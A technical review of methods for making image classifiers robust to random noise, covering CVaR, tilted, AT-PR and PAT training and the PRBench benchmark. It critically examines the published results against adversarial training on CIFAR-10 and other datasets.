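The family in the experiments consists of mixtures of up to 12 Gaussian distributions. A small network sets their centres, spreads and proportions, and may use the image, its label or both as input. Each draw from the mixture is a short list of numbers, which a further step smoothly enlarges to cover the whole image and squeezes into the allowed range. The researchers train the small network for 50 passes through the training images to make a fixed classifier fail as often as possible. They then use the trained network to generate noise for test images. The scores cover only images that the classifier gets right without noise.

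For ResNet-18, a common small network, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 (twice the usual limit), uniform noise gives 97.21%, Gaussian noise 95.28%, and the searched distribution 76.29%. A three-step PGD attack leaves 3.10%, and AutoAttack leaves 0%. A tester who assumes uniform noise may therefore be far too optimistic, but the searched noise is still much milder than an attack.

The researchers prove that the measure always lies between adversarial accuracy and accuracy under any fixed distribution in the family. An unrestricted family includes distributions that put all their probability on a single perturbation. The least favourable of these always draws the most damaging perturbation, so the measure equals adversarial accuracy. Restricting the family places the measure between the two extremes. In these experiments, the restriction comes from the number of Gaussians and the smoothness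 of the patterns, which the researchers chose largely for computational reasons and not from knowledge of any camera.

The search also does not find the minimum even within its family of distributions. Input-independent noise is a special case of input-dependent noise, so the least favourable input-dependent distribution should score no higher than the least favourable input-independent one. Yet with seven Gaussians, the reported scores are 84.17% for input-dependent noise and 73.25% for input-independent noise. The input-dependent score is also higher at 4/255 and 8/255. The paper nevertheless concludes that stronger dependence consistently lowers the score.

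Other results in the paper also suggest that the search does not always reach the true minimum. In a trial on a small set of images, the share of correct answers fell from 39% after 100 training passes to 25% after 500, and it had not levelled off. Searching over individual pixels without the smoothing step gave 36.92% at 16/255 in one setting, but the researchers left this version out of the main experiments because it was unstable and needed a lot of computation. The measured score is conservative compared with uniform noise, but it is only an upper bound on the true minimum, just as a failed attack gives only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy.

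The paper also compares the scores with natural-looking corruptions. Motion blur at its mildest setting reduced ResNet-18 to 73.65% of its clean accuracy, which is much closer to the searched score of 76.29% than to the 97.21% under uniform noise. The agreement is weaker across the four CIFAR-10 networks, however. Their results under blur all lie between 73.65% and 77.30%, while their searched scores range from 74.53% to 86.84%, and the network with the highest searched score ranks third under blur.

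Scoring only the correctly classified images also affects comparisons between networks. Adversarial training raised ResNet-18's searched score from 76.29% to 95.59%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.72% to 72.42%. As a share of all test images, the searched score rose only from about 67% to 69%, and the score under uniform noise fell from 85% to 72%. The search may also have been weaker against the adversarially trained network, because it relied on image features from a network with standard training.

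## Training objectives that weight the worst perturbations

Corruption training gives every random perturbation of an image the same weight, while adversarial training gives all the weight to the most damaging one that an attack finds. The simplest way to train for something in between is to draw perturbations at random and let those with high losses count for more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call this risk-based training and write its objective as

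$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{R}\big(\ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),y),\ \delta\sim P\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $\mathcal{R}$ reduces the losses of all the perturbations of one image to a single number. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the mean, the method is corruption training. The tail average, the tilted loss, the entropic value at risk and the $q$-norm give intermediate methods. Two recent methods instead start from an attack and change which of the resulting examples the network trains on or how much each one counts.

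### CVaR training

Robey and colleagues wanted to improve quantile accuracy, but it is hard to optimise directly because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. They instead minimise the tail average (CVaR) of the loss, which is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile.

With the cross-entropy loss, a low enough tail average guarantees that an image passes. A network that misclassifies an input gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the average of the worst 1% of losses is below $\ln 2$, the 1% quantile is too. At most 1% of perturbations can then cause errors, so the image passes at a tolerance of 1%.

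The training objective inserts the minimisation formula for the tail average into the average over images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\max(\ell(\delta)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}\Big]$$

Every image has its own threshold $\alpha$. For each batch of $B$ images, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
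2. Move the image's threshold by a step of size $\eta$:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\eta\Big(1-\frac{1}{\rho M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\ell(\delta_k)\ge\alpha\big]\Big)$$

3. Repeat these two steps several times with new draws.
4. Update the network's weights with the gradient

$$g=\frac{1}{\rho M B}\sum_{j,k:\ \ell_{jk}>\alpha_j}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{jk}$$

where $\ell_{jk}$ is the loss of image $j$ under perturbation $k$.

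The sum in step 2 counts the losses that reach the threshold $\alpha$. The threshold rises if they make up more than a fraction $\rho$ of the draws and falls if they make up less, so it settles near the $\rho$-quantile. In step 4, only perturbations with a loss above the threshold affect the network. Finding $\alpha$ is a convex problem in one variable for any network, whereas an attack has to search thousands of pixel values for the maximum of an irregular function.

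Robey and colleagues describe the method as needing considerably less compute than adversarial training, but their final settings make this doubtful. They used 20 draws per image because more draws gave more robustness, and found up to about ten threshold steps useful. One update therefore takes between 20 and 200 runs of the network per image. A ten-step PGD attack takes ten runs, although each also needs a gradient.

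### Results of CVaR training

The table shows results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. ProbAcc(0.01) covers all test images, including those the network misclassifies even without perturbation. DALE is an earlier adversarial-training method by some of the same researchers.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
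| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 8.93 | 76.46 |
| $q$-norm | 85.07 | 84.41 | 3.24 | 74.76 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 84.69 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

CVaR training has the highest quantile accuracy, 5.65 points above DALE, although the paper's text puts its lead over all baselines at more than six points, which the paper's table contradicts. It also keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy of standard training, which accounts for much of its lead over adversarial training. The CVaR-trained network starts with clean accuracy 9.4 points higher than the PGD-trained network's, so it stays ahead on ProbAcc(0.01) even though it loses 5.3 points between the two measures and the PGD-trained network loses only 2.1.

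The lead is smaller on the other two datasets, where adversarial training nearly matched CVaR training's quantile accuracy and was far more accurate under PGD. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ProbAcc(0.01) was 91.74% for CVaR training and 89.19% for DALE, while accuracy under PGD was 3.11% and 51.98%, respectively. On MNIST, quantile accuracy was 98.54% for CVaR training and 98.34% for PGD training, while accuracy under PGD was 26.03% and 94.45%.

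Bungert and colleagues found that the original objective can reward a network that misclassifies the unperturbed images, but this flaw did no visible harm here. On all three datasets, clean accuracy was either within about half a percentage point of that from standard training or higher.

Robey and colleagues present the algorithm as spanning the full range from the average to the worst case. In theory, the objective approaches the worst case as $\rho$ goes to zero, and they show that reducing $\rho$ raises adversarial accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. However, the version in the table has an accuracy of 0.71% under PGD, lower than that of the undefended network, so it offers no protection against an attacker who can compute gradients. The algorithm trains only on random draws, and no choice of $\rho$ can add perturbations that are missing from its sample. If a flat decision boundary depends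 equally on all 3,072 pixel values, the most harmful of 20 uniform draws moves an image, on average, 1.9% as far towards the boundary as the worst allowed perturbation would.

Small values of $\rho$ can also cause large jumps in the threshold, because 1% of 20 draws is only a fifth of a draw. With the published step size of 1 and $\rho=0.01$, the threshold falls by 1 if no loss reaches it and rises by 4 if a single loss does. A loss of 4 means that the network gives the correct class a probability below 2%, so after one such jump hardly any perturbation exceeds the threshold and the image contributes no gradient. Robey and colleagues found, to their surprise, that larger values of $\rho$ tended to give higher quantile accuracy, and suggested unstable training at small values as a possible reason.

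They chose $\rho$ by validation from eight values, including 1, 2, 3 and 4. But $\rho$ is the fraction of perturbations in the tail, so it cannot meaningfully exceed 1. Above 1, the inner problem has no minimum and the threshold keeps falling. At $\rho=4$ it drops by at least 0.75 per step. Once it is below zero, every perturbation's loss exceeds it, because cross-entropy is never negative, and the weight update is a quarter of the ordinary average over random noise. At these settings, CVaR training is the same as corruption training with 20 draws per image and a smaller step.

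The paper lists the values but does not specify which one was used for each table. The comparison also lacks a network trained on the plain average of 20 draws per image, so it is unclear how much of the 9.4-point lead over the noise-trained network comes from weighting the tail and how much from the additional draws.

### Tilted, entropic and $q$-norm training

Tilted training replaces the cutoff with smooth weights, proportional to $e^{\,t\,\ell}$. Robey and colleagues report that its gradient becomes unstable for large $t$ when they train deep networks. This happens because the highest loss in a sample dominates the weights. If the two highest losses are 3 and 1, the first counts 7.4 times as much as the second at $t=1$, and nearly 500 million times as much at $t=10$. The update then depends almost entirely on one perturbation, and the next sample has a different highest loss, with a different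 gradient. Drawing more perturbations reduces the instability only slowly, because the exact gradient at large $t$ depends on perturbations too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the tilted network had higher accuracy under PGD than the standard network but lower quantile accuracy, as it did on SVHN and MNIST. These figures may not be a fair test of tilting over perturbations. Robey and colleagues list the tilted baseline as a variant of ordinary training and mention random perturbations only for the next entry, so they may have tilted over the images in a batch, as Li and colleagues originally did.

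PRASS (2024), short for probabilistic risk-averse robust learning with stochastic search, minimises the entropic value at risk. The engineer sets a tail fraction, and the minimisation picks the tilt $t$. High losses still get exponential weights, so the objective remains difficult to estimate from a few random draws. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) groups PRASS with CVaR training as methods that have difficulty maintaining competitive accuracy under attack.

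The $q$-norm gives each perturbation a weight proportional to $\ell^{\,q-1}$, which at $q=1000$ puts nearly all the weight on the perturbations with the highest losses. Path sampling can find such perturbations, but at Rice and colleagues' test setting, one estimate takes 500 gradient computations per image, 50 times as many as a ten-step PGD attack. Training needs a new estimate for each image in every pass through the data, which is why they trained at length only on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained with the method had lower accuracy than the standard network on clean images and under random noise, as well as lower quantile accuracy, and was only two points more accurate under PGD.

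### AT-PR and the widest failing region

Adversarial training easily finds harmful perturbations, but the one with the highest loss may lie in a tiny region that random noise never hits. Zhao compares the loss around an image to a landscape with peaks. Adversarial training looks for the tallest peak, but a method meant to lower the failure probability should look for the widest one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, turned this idea into a method called AT-PR. It replaces the inner maximisation of adversarial training, in which the attack looks for the highest loss, with a search for the failing perturbation that has the most room around it:

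$$\max_{\delta,\,r}\ r\quad\text{such that the network errs everywhere within distance } r \text{ of } x+\delta$$

Solving this exactly is infeasible, so AT-PR approximates the solution. It runs ten PGD attacks on each image, with random starting points, between 7 and 12 steps, and random step sizes. Around each adversarial example, it estimates the size of the region where every input is misclassified by searching for the nearby decision boundary. It then trains the network on the example with the largest region.

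The method can only select from regions that the ten attacks reach. If 10% of starting points lead to a region, at least one of the ten attacks reaches it about 65% of the time. If 1% do, the chance is just under 10%. A wide region should be reachable from many starting points, which helps the method find it, but this isn't guaranteed.

It is also uncertain how often the widest and tallest loss peaks differ. They coincide near a flat boundary, because the point furthest beyond the boundary has both the highest loss and the most room around it. AT-PR should therefore behave much like PGD training, except where the boundary is strongly curved or there are several separate failing regions.

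Zhang and colleagues trained 38 models on common image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They report that AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training did, with more consistent results across inputs and a smaller loss of generalisation. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a later paper that shares two of its three authors with the AT-PR work, reports a smaller advantage. Its experiments measure how often predictions survive random noise, using two networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At a noise scale of 0.1, AT-PR and PGD training were within 0.2 points of each other in all four cases. At a scale of 0.2, AT-PR was better by 0.25 to 2.59 points. Compared with PGD training, its accuracy was 1.0 to 6.5 points lower under PGD attack and 0.6 to 1.8 points lower on clean images.

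A theoretical argument for AT-PR's better generalisation does not help explain these results. It bounds the failure rate on new data by the rate on the training data plus, among other terms, the total variation distance between the adversarial examples used in training and natural noise. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. AT-PR trains on examples the current network gets wrong, which make up a fraction $p$ of natural noise, so the distance is at least $1-p$. For a network that fails on 5% of perturbations, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore at least 95%.

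The method requires substantial computation. Its ten attacks average 9.5 steps each, for a total of about 95 gradient steps per image, compared with ten for PGD training. The boundary searches add as many as 20 iterations for each candidate. *PRBench* identifies lower training efficiency as the method's drawback.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also begin with adversarial examples but give the most damaging ones less weight. Their method, PAT, uses two probability distributions around an image. The first is Gaussian noise, $P$, which makes small changes more likely than large ones. The second, $V$, favours perturbations with a high loss:

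$$V(\delta)=\frac{e^{\,c\,\ell(\delta)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the two gives an adversarial distribution, $A(\delta)\propto P(\delta)\,e^{\,c\,\ell(\delta)}$, which favours perturbations that are both small and harmful. PAT aims to draw from $A$ with Langevin dynamics, a procedure that follows the gradient towards higher probability and adds a little random noise at every step. The network then trains on the samples $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_B$ with the weights

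$$w_i=\frac{e^{-c\,\ell(\delta_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{-c\,\ell(\delta_j)}}$$

The justification for the method is a theorem about the failure probability $p(x)$ under the noise $P$:

$$p(x)\le\frac{\log Z-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,V)}{\gamma}$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the noise, and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $c\,\ell$ at which the network makes an error. In the researchers' geometric interpretation of the bound, training pushes the noise and harmful distributions apart, leaving less overlap where adversarial examples can exist.

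The numerator is simpler than it looks. By the definition of KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,V)=\mathbb{E}_P[\log P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log V]=-H(P)-c\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\log Z$$

Substituting this into the bound cancels both $H(P)$ and $\log Z$, which leaves

$$p(x)\le\frac{c\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}{\gamma}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}=\gamma/c$ is the smallest loss at which the network errs. This is Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has a small average can only rarely be large. The paper's appendix contains the same identity, though its main text keeps the version with the two distributions. Since every error has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, the failure probability is at most the mean loss under noise divided by 0.69. For the example with a mean loss of 0.217 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives a limit of 31%.

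The objective that follows from the theorem is therefore the average loss under random noise, which corruption training also minimises. The cancellation removes $Z$ from this objective, which undermines an interpretation in the paper's appendix that treats $\log Z$ as a safeguard against weaknesses far from the training image.

### How opposite weights can have the same aim

CVaR and tilted training give high losses more weight, and PAT gives them less. Both claim to improve probabilistic robustness. The contradiction disappears once we take into account where the samples come from. PAT's samples already over-represent high losses by a factor of $e^{\,c\,\ell}$, and its weights divide by the same factor:

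$$A(\delta)\,e^{-c\,\ell(\delta)}\ \propto\ P(\delta)\,e^{\,c\,\ell(\delta)}\,e^{-c\,\ell(\delta)}=P(\delta)$$

The paper proves that, with exact sampling and many samples per image, the weighted gradient is the same as the gradient of corruption training. In that case, the method uses a lot of computation to search for harmful perturbations, then uses the weights to undo the effect of the search.

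In practice, PAT draws only one perturbation per image and compares the weights across a batch of different images. The full weights would then nearly remove the hardest images from training. With the published value of $c=0.42$, an image with a loss of 10 would get 1.5% of the weight of an image with zero loss. The researchers therefore replace $c$ in the weights with a much smaller number, $\beta=0.001$, but keep $c=0.42$ in the sampling. They prove that, for each image, the method then minimises a tilted loss with $t=c-\beta=0.419$. The method also gives slightly less weight to the most vulnerable images.

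| Method | Source of the samples | Weight of a sample | Net weight relative to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption training | $P$ | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR training | $P$ | $1/\rho$ above $\alpha$, otherwise 0 | $1/\rho$ above $\alpha$, otherwise 0 |
| Tilted training | $P$ | $e^{\,t\,\ell}$ | $e^{\,t\,\ell}$ |
| PAT, full weights | $A$ | $e^{-0.42\,\ell}$ | 1 |
| PAT with $\beta=0.001$ | $A$ | $e^{-0.001\,\ell}$ | $e^{\,0.419\,\ell}$ |

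As formulated, the practical version of PAT gives high losses more weight, as tilted training does. The theorem that motivates it therefore supports it less strongly, because the paper's bound on the failure probability is tightest for the plain average and gets looser as the tilt grows.

The plain average and the tail average of the loss also limit the failure probability, and the tail average gives the tighter limit. To guarantee that an image passes at a tolerance of 1%, the mean loss must be below 0.0069, a hundredth of $\ln 2$. The tail average gives the same guarantee if the average of the worst 1% of losses is below 0.69, which is always true when the mean is below 0.0069. In the example, the mean loss guarantees a pass at tolerances of 31% and above, and the tail average does so from about 20%. Both are far above the true failure probability of 1%.

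Practical arguments also support either direction. The network learns little from perturbations it already classifies correctly and confidently, which is a reason to give low losses less weight. But every error counts equally toward failure probability, however high its loss. Reducing a loss from 10 to 5 leaves the prediction wrong, while reducing a loss from 0.8 to 0.6 corrects it. A method meant to reduce errors may therefore do best to concentrate on perturbations just beyond the decision boundary and give less weight to both extremes, though none of these methods does so explicitly.

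### PAT in practice

The published settings suggest that PAT works differently from its theory. With a step size of 0.3, Langevin dynamics must add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.77 to each pixel at every step to sample from $A$, but the experiments used 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is close to an ordinary gradient attack with a penalty on the squared size of the perturbation. The published constant for the distance term also makes $P$ a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel, wider than the whole brightness scale from 0 to 1, so most exact samples would have looked like static and been useless for training.

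The weights hardly matter either, because at $\beta=0.001$ a sample with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of a sample with a loss of zero. PAT as tested is thus close to adversarial training with a soft penalty on distance instead of a fixed limit. The accuracy of PAT networks under PGD supports this reading, since it is far above the roughly 1% that noise training gave in Robey and colleagues' experiments.

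The table gives the main results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of 100 random perturbations per image that the network withstands, at noise scales about three and six times the usual limit of 8/255. These scores are higher than the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, so they must leave out most images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. CLP is adversarial training with an added penalty term.

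| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Noise scale 0.1 | Noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75 | 0.00 | 49.82 | 16.36 |
| PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| CLP | 83.23 | 44.11 | 95.37 | 78.77 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

PAT scored highest under noise in this comparison and for the other three combinations of network and dataset. At a noise scale of 0.1, it led the best rival by 0.12 to 0.32 points. That lead is about as large as the standard error from the choice of test images, which is up to 0.2 points for the CIFAR-10 scores. At a scale of 0.2, the lead was 0.26 to 3.54 points. If each network was scored on exactly the images it classifies correctly without noise, CLP withstands noise of scale 0.1 on 79.4% of all test images, and PAT on 78.8%.

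PAT networks were 5 to 15 points less accurate under PGD than PGD-trained networks. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which they say keep the network from concentrating on extreme examples. But PAT had nearly the same accuracy under PGD without the weights (32.15% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.53% with them). The gap must come from how PAT generates its examples, perhaps because PAT trains with a penalty on total distance, while the test attack uses a fixed limit per pixel.

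The researchers also credit the weights with much of the gain under noise. At a scale of 0.2, adding them raised the larger network's score on CIFAR-100 from 63.98% to 67.12%, but the ResNet-18's score on CIFAR-100 barely changed (59.83% without them and 59.78% with them). Adding the weights to ordinary PGD training gave mixed results, from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.2 points, and the largest gain came with a drop in clean accuracy from 49.55% to 44.87%. Weights that differ by about 1% are unlikely to cause changes of three points. Training runs of the same method can differ by chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show by how much.

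PAT uses 100 gradient steps per image, ten times as many as the PGD training in the comparison. Each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took about seven minutes on one RTX 5090, a fast consumer graphics card, so all 100 passes took nearly twelve hours.

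## Benchmark comparisons with adversarial training

Papers on new training methods use different baselines, noise levels and metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues published PRBench, since revised, to run the methods through the same tests. The benchmark covers 229 trained networks, seven image datasets and ten network designs, from a four-layer network for MNIST to a transformer with 307 million weights. Its main finding is that adversarial training also produces high probabilistic robustness, whereas training for probabilistic robustness gives almost no protection against attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe probabilistic robustness as coming "for free" with adversarial training, but whether it does depends on which images are counted and how strong the noise is.

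### What PRBench measures

The 13 training methods include standard training, corruption training with three kinds of noise (uniform, Gaussian and Laplace), CVaR training and AT-PR. Another six are forms of adversarial training, and the thirteenth is a faster variant of one of those six. The paper groups PRASS, which minimises the entropic value at risk, with CVaR training and gives no separate results for PRASS. Training perturbations are at most 8/255 per pixel, or 0.3 on MNIST.

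The six adversarial methods differ mainly in their loss. PGD training uses cross-entropy both to find harmful perturbations and to train on them. TRADES, MART, ALP and CLP add a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. KL-PGD, which Zhang and colleagues introduce, searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, measured by KL divergence, then trains on it with cross-entropy.

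The researchers measure adversarial accuracy with PGD at 10 and 20 steps, AutoAttack, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares class scores directly instead of following the cross-entropy loss. To measure robustness to noise, they draw 100 random perturbations of each image and report the average share classified correctly, along with the quantile accuracy at tolerances of 10%, 5% and 1%.

Adversarial accuracy is calculated over all test images, whereas both noise measures leave out the images that the network misclassifies without noise. A network can therefore lose clean accuracy without scoring lower on robustness to noise.

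### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18. The fifth column, calculated here as the product of the second and fourth, is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both without noise and under at least 99 of the 100 random perturbations.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), only images correct when clean | Correct and robust, all images (calculated here) |
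|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 84.8 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 98.22 | 81.9 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 98.14 | 85.9 |

On PRBench's own measure, every adversarial method beats noise training and CVaR training by at least 2.9 points. Over all images, noise training ranks first, and PGD training falls below standard training. Random perturbations at this noise level reduce accuracy by 9.7 points for the standard network and only 1.7 for the PGD-trained network, but PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, which outweighs that 8-point advantage.

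The evidence that the reverse does not hold is much stronger. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the networks trained on uniform noise or with CVaR to zero. The CVaR network keeps 41.79% accuracy under ten-step PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner attack also reduces it to zero, which shows that PGD failed to find effective perturbations that exist.

The intermediate measure and the average rank the standard network and KL-PGD differently here. If misclassified images count as failures, the standard network's average accuracy under the same noise is 92.6%, compared with 87.2% for KL-PGD. At a tolerance of 1%, however, KL-PGD is slightly ahead, because the standard network has many more images on which a few per cent of perturbations cause errors.

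The six adversarial methods score almost the same on PRBench's version of the measure, between 97.85% and 98.22%, with a standard error of about 0.15 points from the choice of test images. Over all images, their scores range from 72.4% for ALP to 85.9% for KL-PGD, almost entirely because their clean accuracy differs.

### Which images to count

The right denominator depends on what the user wants to know. A user who wants to know how many inputs a system will handle correctly despite noise should count all inputs. If a sorting machine mistakes a bottle for a can, the operator has the same problem whether or not noise caused the mistake.

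Leaving out misclassified inputs makes sense if the clean answers are already known to be right. For example, an engineer might check a camera's answers on a fixed set of parts at installation and then want to know whether a dirty lens will change them. The restricted measure also helps to find the cause of failures. If it is high and clean accuracy is low, reducing the noise will not help much.

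Scoring a network only on the images it classifies correctly without noise is less suitable for ranking networks, because each network is scored on a different set of images. The excluded images are probably among the hardest for the network, so a less accurate network gets an easier test. On CIFAR-100, the ALP-trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 56% of clean images and has a quantile accuracy of 96.25% on the rest. The standard network misclassifies only 24% and has a quantile accuracy of 66.44% on the rest. Over all images, the standard network scores higher, with 50.5% against 42.0% (calculated here). Scoring both networks on the images that both classify correctly would be a fairer comparison of robustness alone.

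Zhang and colleagues chose their denominator because, they report, the code of Robey and colleagues included misclassified images when computing quantile accuracy. They say that an image on which a network is "robustly wrong" should get no credit. That principle is sound, but the published formula already gives such images no credit, because it compares the network's answer under noise with the true label. A misclassified image passes only if noise nearly always corrects the mistake, which is the flaw that Bungert and colleagues analysed theoretically.

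The published scores are consistent with the formula. Robey and colleagues' quantile accuracies on CIFAR-10 are all below the same network's clean accuracy, for example 82.32% against 84.38% for PGD training. If robustly wrong images had earned credit, some scores would probably have exceeded clean accuracy. To support their change, Zhang and colleagues also quote another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. That rule keeps the image in the denominator, as the last column of the table does.

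The denominator also does not explain why the two papers' results for CVaR training differ. Over all images, the figures for PGD training are nearly the same (82.3% in the earlier paper and 82.2% in PRBench). CVaR training scores 88.6% in the earlier paper and 83.2% in PRBench, while noise training scores 79.2% and 89.4%, so the order of the two methods is reversed. A different choice of $\rho$ might explain the CVaR result. Robey and colleagues found that smaller values lower clean accuracy and raise accuracy under PGD, and PRBench's CVaR network has lower clean accuracy and higher PGD accuracy than theirs. PRBench doesn't state its value of $\rho$. It is also unclear why noise training, a simple method, scored ten points higher in PRBench.

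### Stronger noise

Adversarial training does much better than noise training when the noise is stronger than that used in training. With uniform noise of up to 0.12 per pixel, almost four times the training limit, the noise-trained ResNet-18 still classifies 70.48% of perturbed copies correctly, and the PGD-trained one 94.85%. These figures again cover only images that are classified correctly when clean. The next table covers all images, with misclassified ones counted as failures, and gives the average accuracy under noise, in per cent, calculated here from the published scores.

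| Training | 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| CVaR | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |

PGD training overtakes uniform-noise training at a noise strength between 0.08 and 0.10, so its advantage under strong noise does not come from the denominator. Someone who cannot predict how strong the noise will be has a good reason to use adversarial training.

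But an engineer who expects strong noise can also train on it, which PRBench doesn't test directly. The row for Gaussian noise suggests that this would help a lot. At the same nominal limit, Gaussian training noise raised accuracy at 0.12 by 13 points over uniform training noise and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It roughly matched PGD training at 0.12 and beat it at every lower level. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 and reported an average accuracy of 90.4%. None of the ResNet-18 networks in the table reaches 83% under uniform noise of up to 0.12, which has a slightly smaller standard deviation of 0.069. This comparison is rough because the networks differ.

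Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks under Gaussian and Laplace noise and concluded that adversarial training makes networks robust to diverse kinds of noise. Scores fell faster for networks trained on the same type of noise used in the test than for PGD-trained networks. Under Gaussian noise at a limit of 0.12, the Gaussian-trained network scored 70.46% and the PGD-trained one 91.54%. Under Laplace noise, the Laplace-trained network scored 65.16% and the PGD-trained one 91.29%.

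These tests may be less diverse than they seem. Gaussian noise at a limit of 0.08 gives nearly the same scores as uniform noise at 0.10: 61.9% and 61.7% for the standard network, 82.5% and 82.3% for the one trained on uniform noise, and 96.7% and 96.6% for the PGD-trained one. Laplace scores are never more than 1.3 points below Gaussian ones. All three kinds of noise change each pixel independently, and when the nearby decision boundary is flat and many pixels are involved, the effect of such noise depends only on its standard deviation. Changing the distribution therefore has much the same effect as increasing the uniform noise by about a quarter. These tests do not show how the networks would perform in fog or low contrast, where Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network did much worse than an ordinary one.

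MNIST is an exception even for independent noise. Under Gaussian noise at a limit of 0.45, the PGD-trained network scored 90.42%, while the network trained on Laplace noise scored 99.52%. Ford and colleagues had found the same weakness in an adversarially trained MNIST network.

### Other datasets and larger networks

The reversal on CIFAR-10 also appears on most of the other datasets. The table gives the share of all images that are classified correctly when clean and are robust at a tolerance of 1%. These shares were calculated for this report. The MNIST results are for the small network, and the others are for a ResNet-18. The noise is uniform and has the same limit as in training.

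| Dataset | Standard | Uniform noise | PGD | KL-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| SVHN | 91.0 | 93.5 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 89.4 | 82.2 | 85.9 |
| CINIC-10 | 36.2 | 78.8 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 | 62.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 56.0 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| ImageNet-50 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 69.0 |

Noise training beats all six adversarial methods on every dataset except MNIST, where adversarial training barely reduces clean accuracy. The case for adversarial training is weakest on ImageNet-50, which has the largest images (224 by 224 pixels). There, the standard network matches the noise-trained one and beats the PGD-trained one by 14 points. On CINIC-10, however, both kinds of robust training are far better than standard training.

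Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained transformers on CIFAR-10. For the largest, ViT-Large, the share of images classified correctly and robustly is 96.0% with noise training, 94.9% with standard training and 86.5% with PGD training (calculated here). PGD training also loses its advantage under strong noise. At a noise limit of 0.12, average accuracy over all images is 89.1% for noise training, 86.7% for standard training and 85.6% for PGD training.

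If this pattern holds for other large pretrained networks, robustness to moderate pixel noise may be easier to get from pretraining than from adversarial training. But pretraining does not protect against attackers. Under AutoAttack, the standard and noise-trained ViT-Large networks have 0% accuracy, and the PGD-trained one has 43.05%.

### Generalisation gaps

PRBench also reports generalisation gaps, which are training scores minus test scores. For average robustness to noise within 8/255, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has a gap of 11.4 points with PGD training, 6.24 with standard training, 4.83 with noise training and 3.9 with CVaR training. For accuracy under 20-step PGD, the gap is 25.02 points with PGD training and close to zero with noise training.

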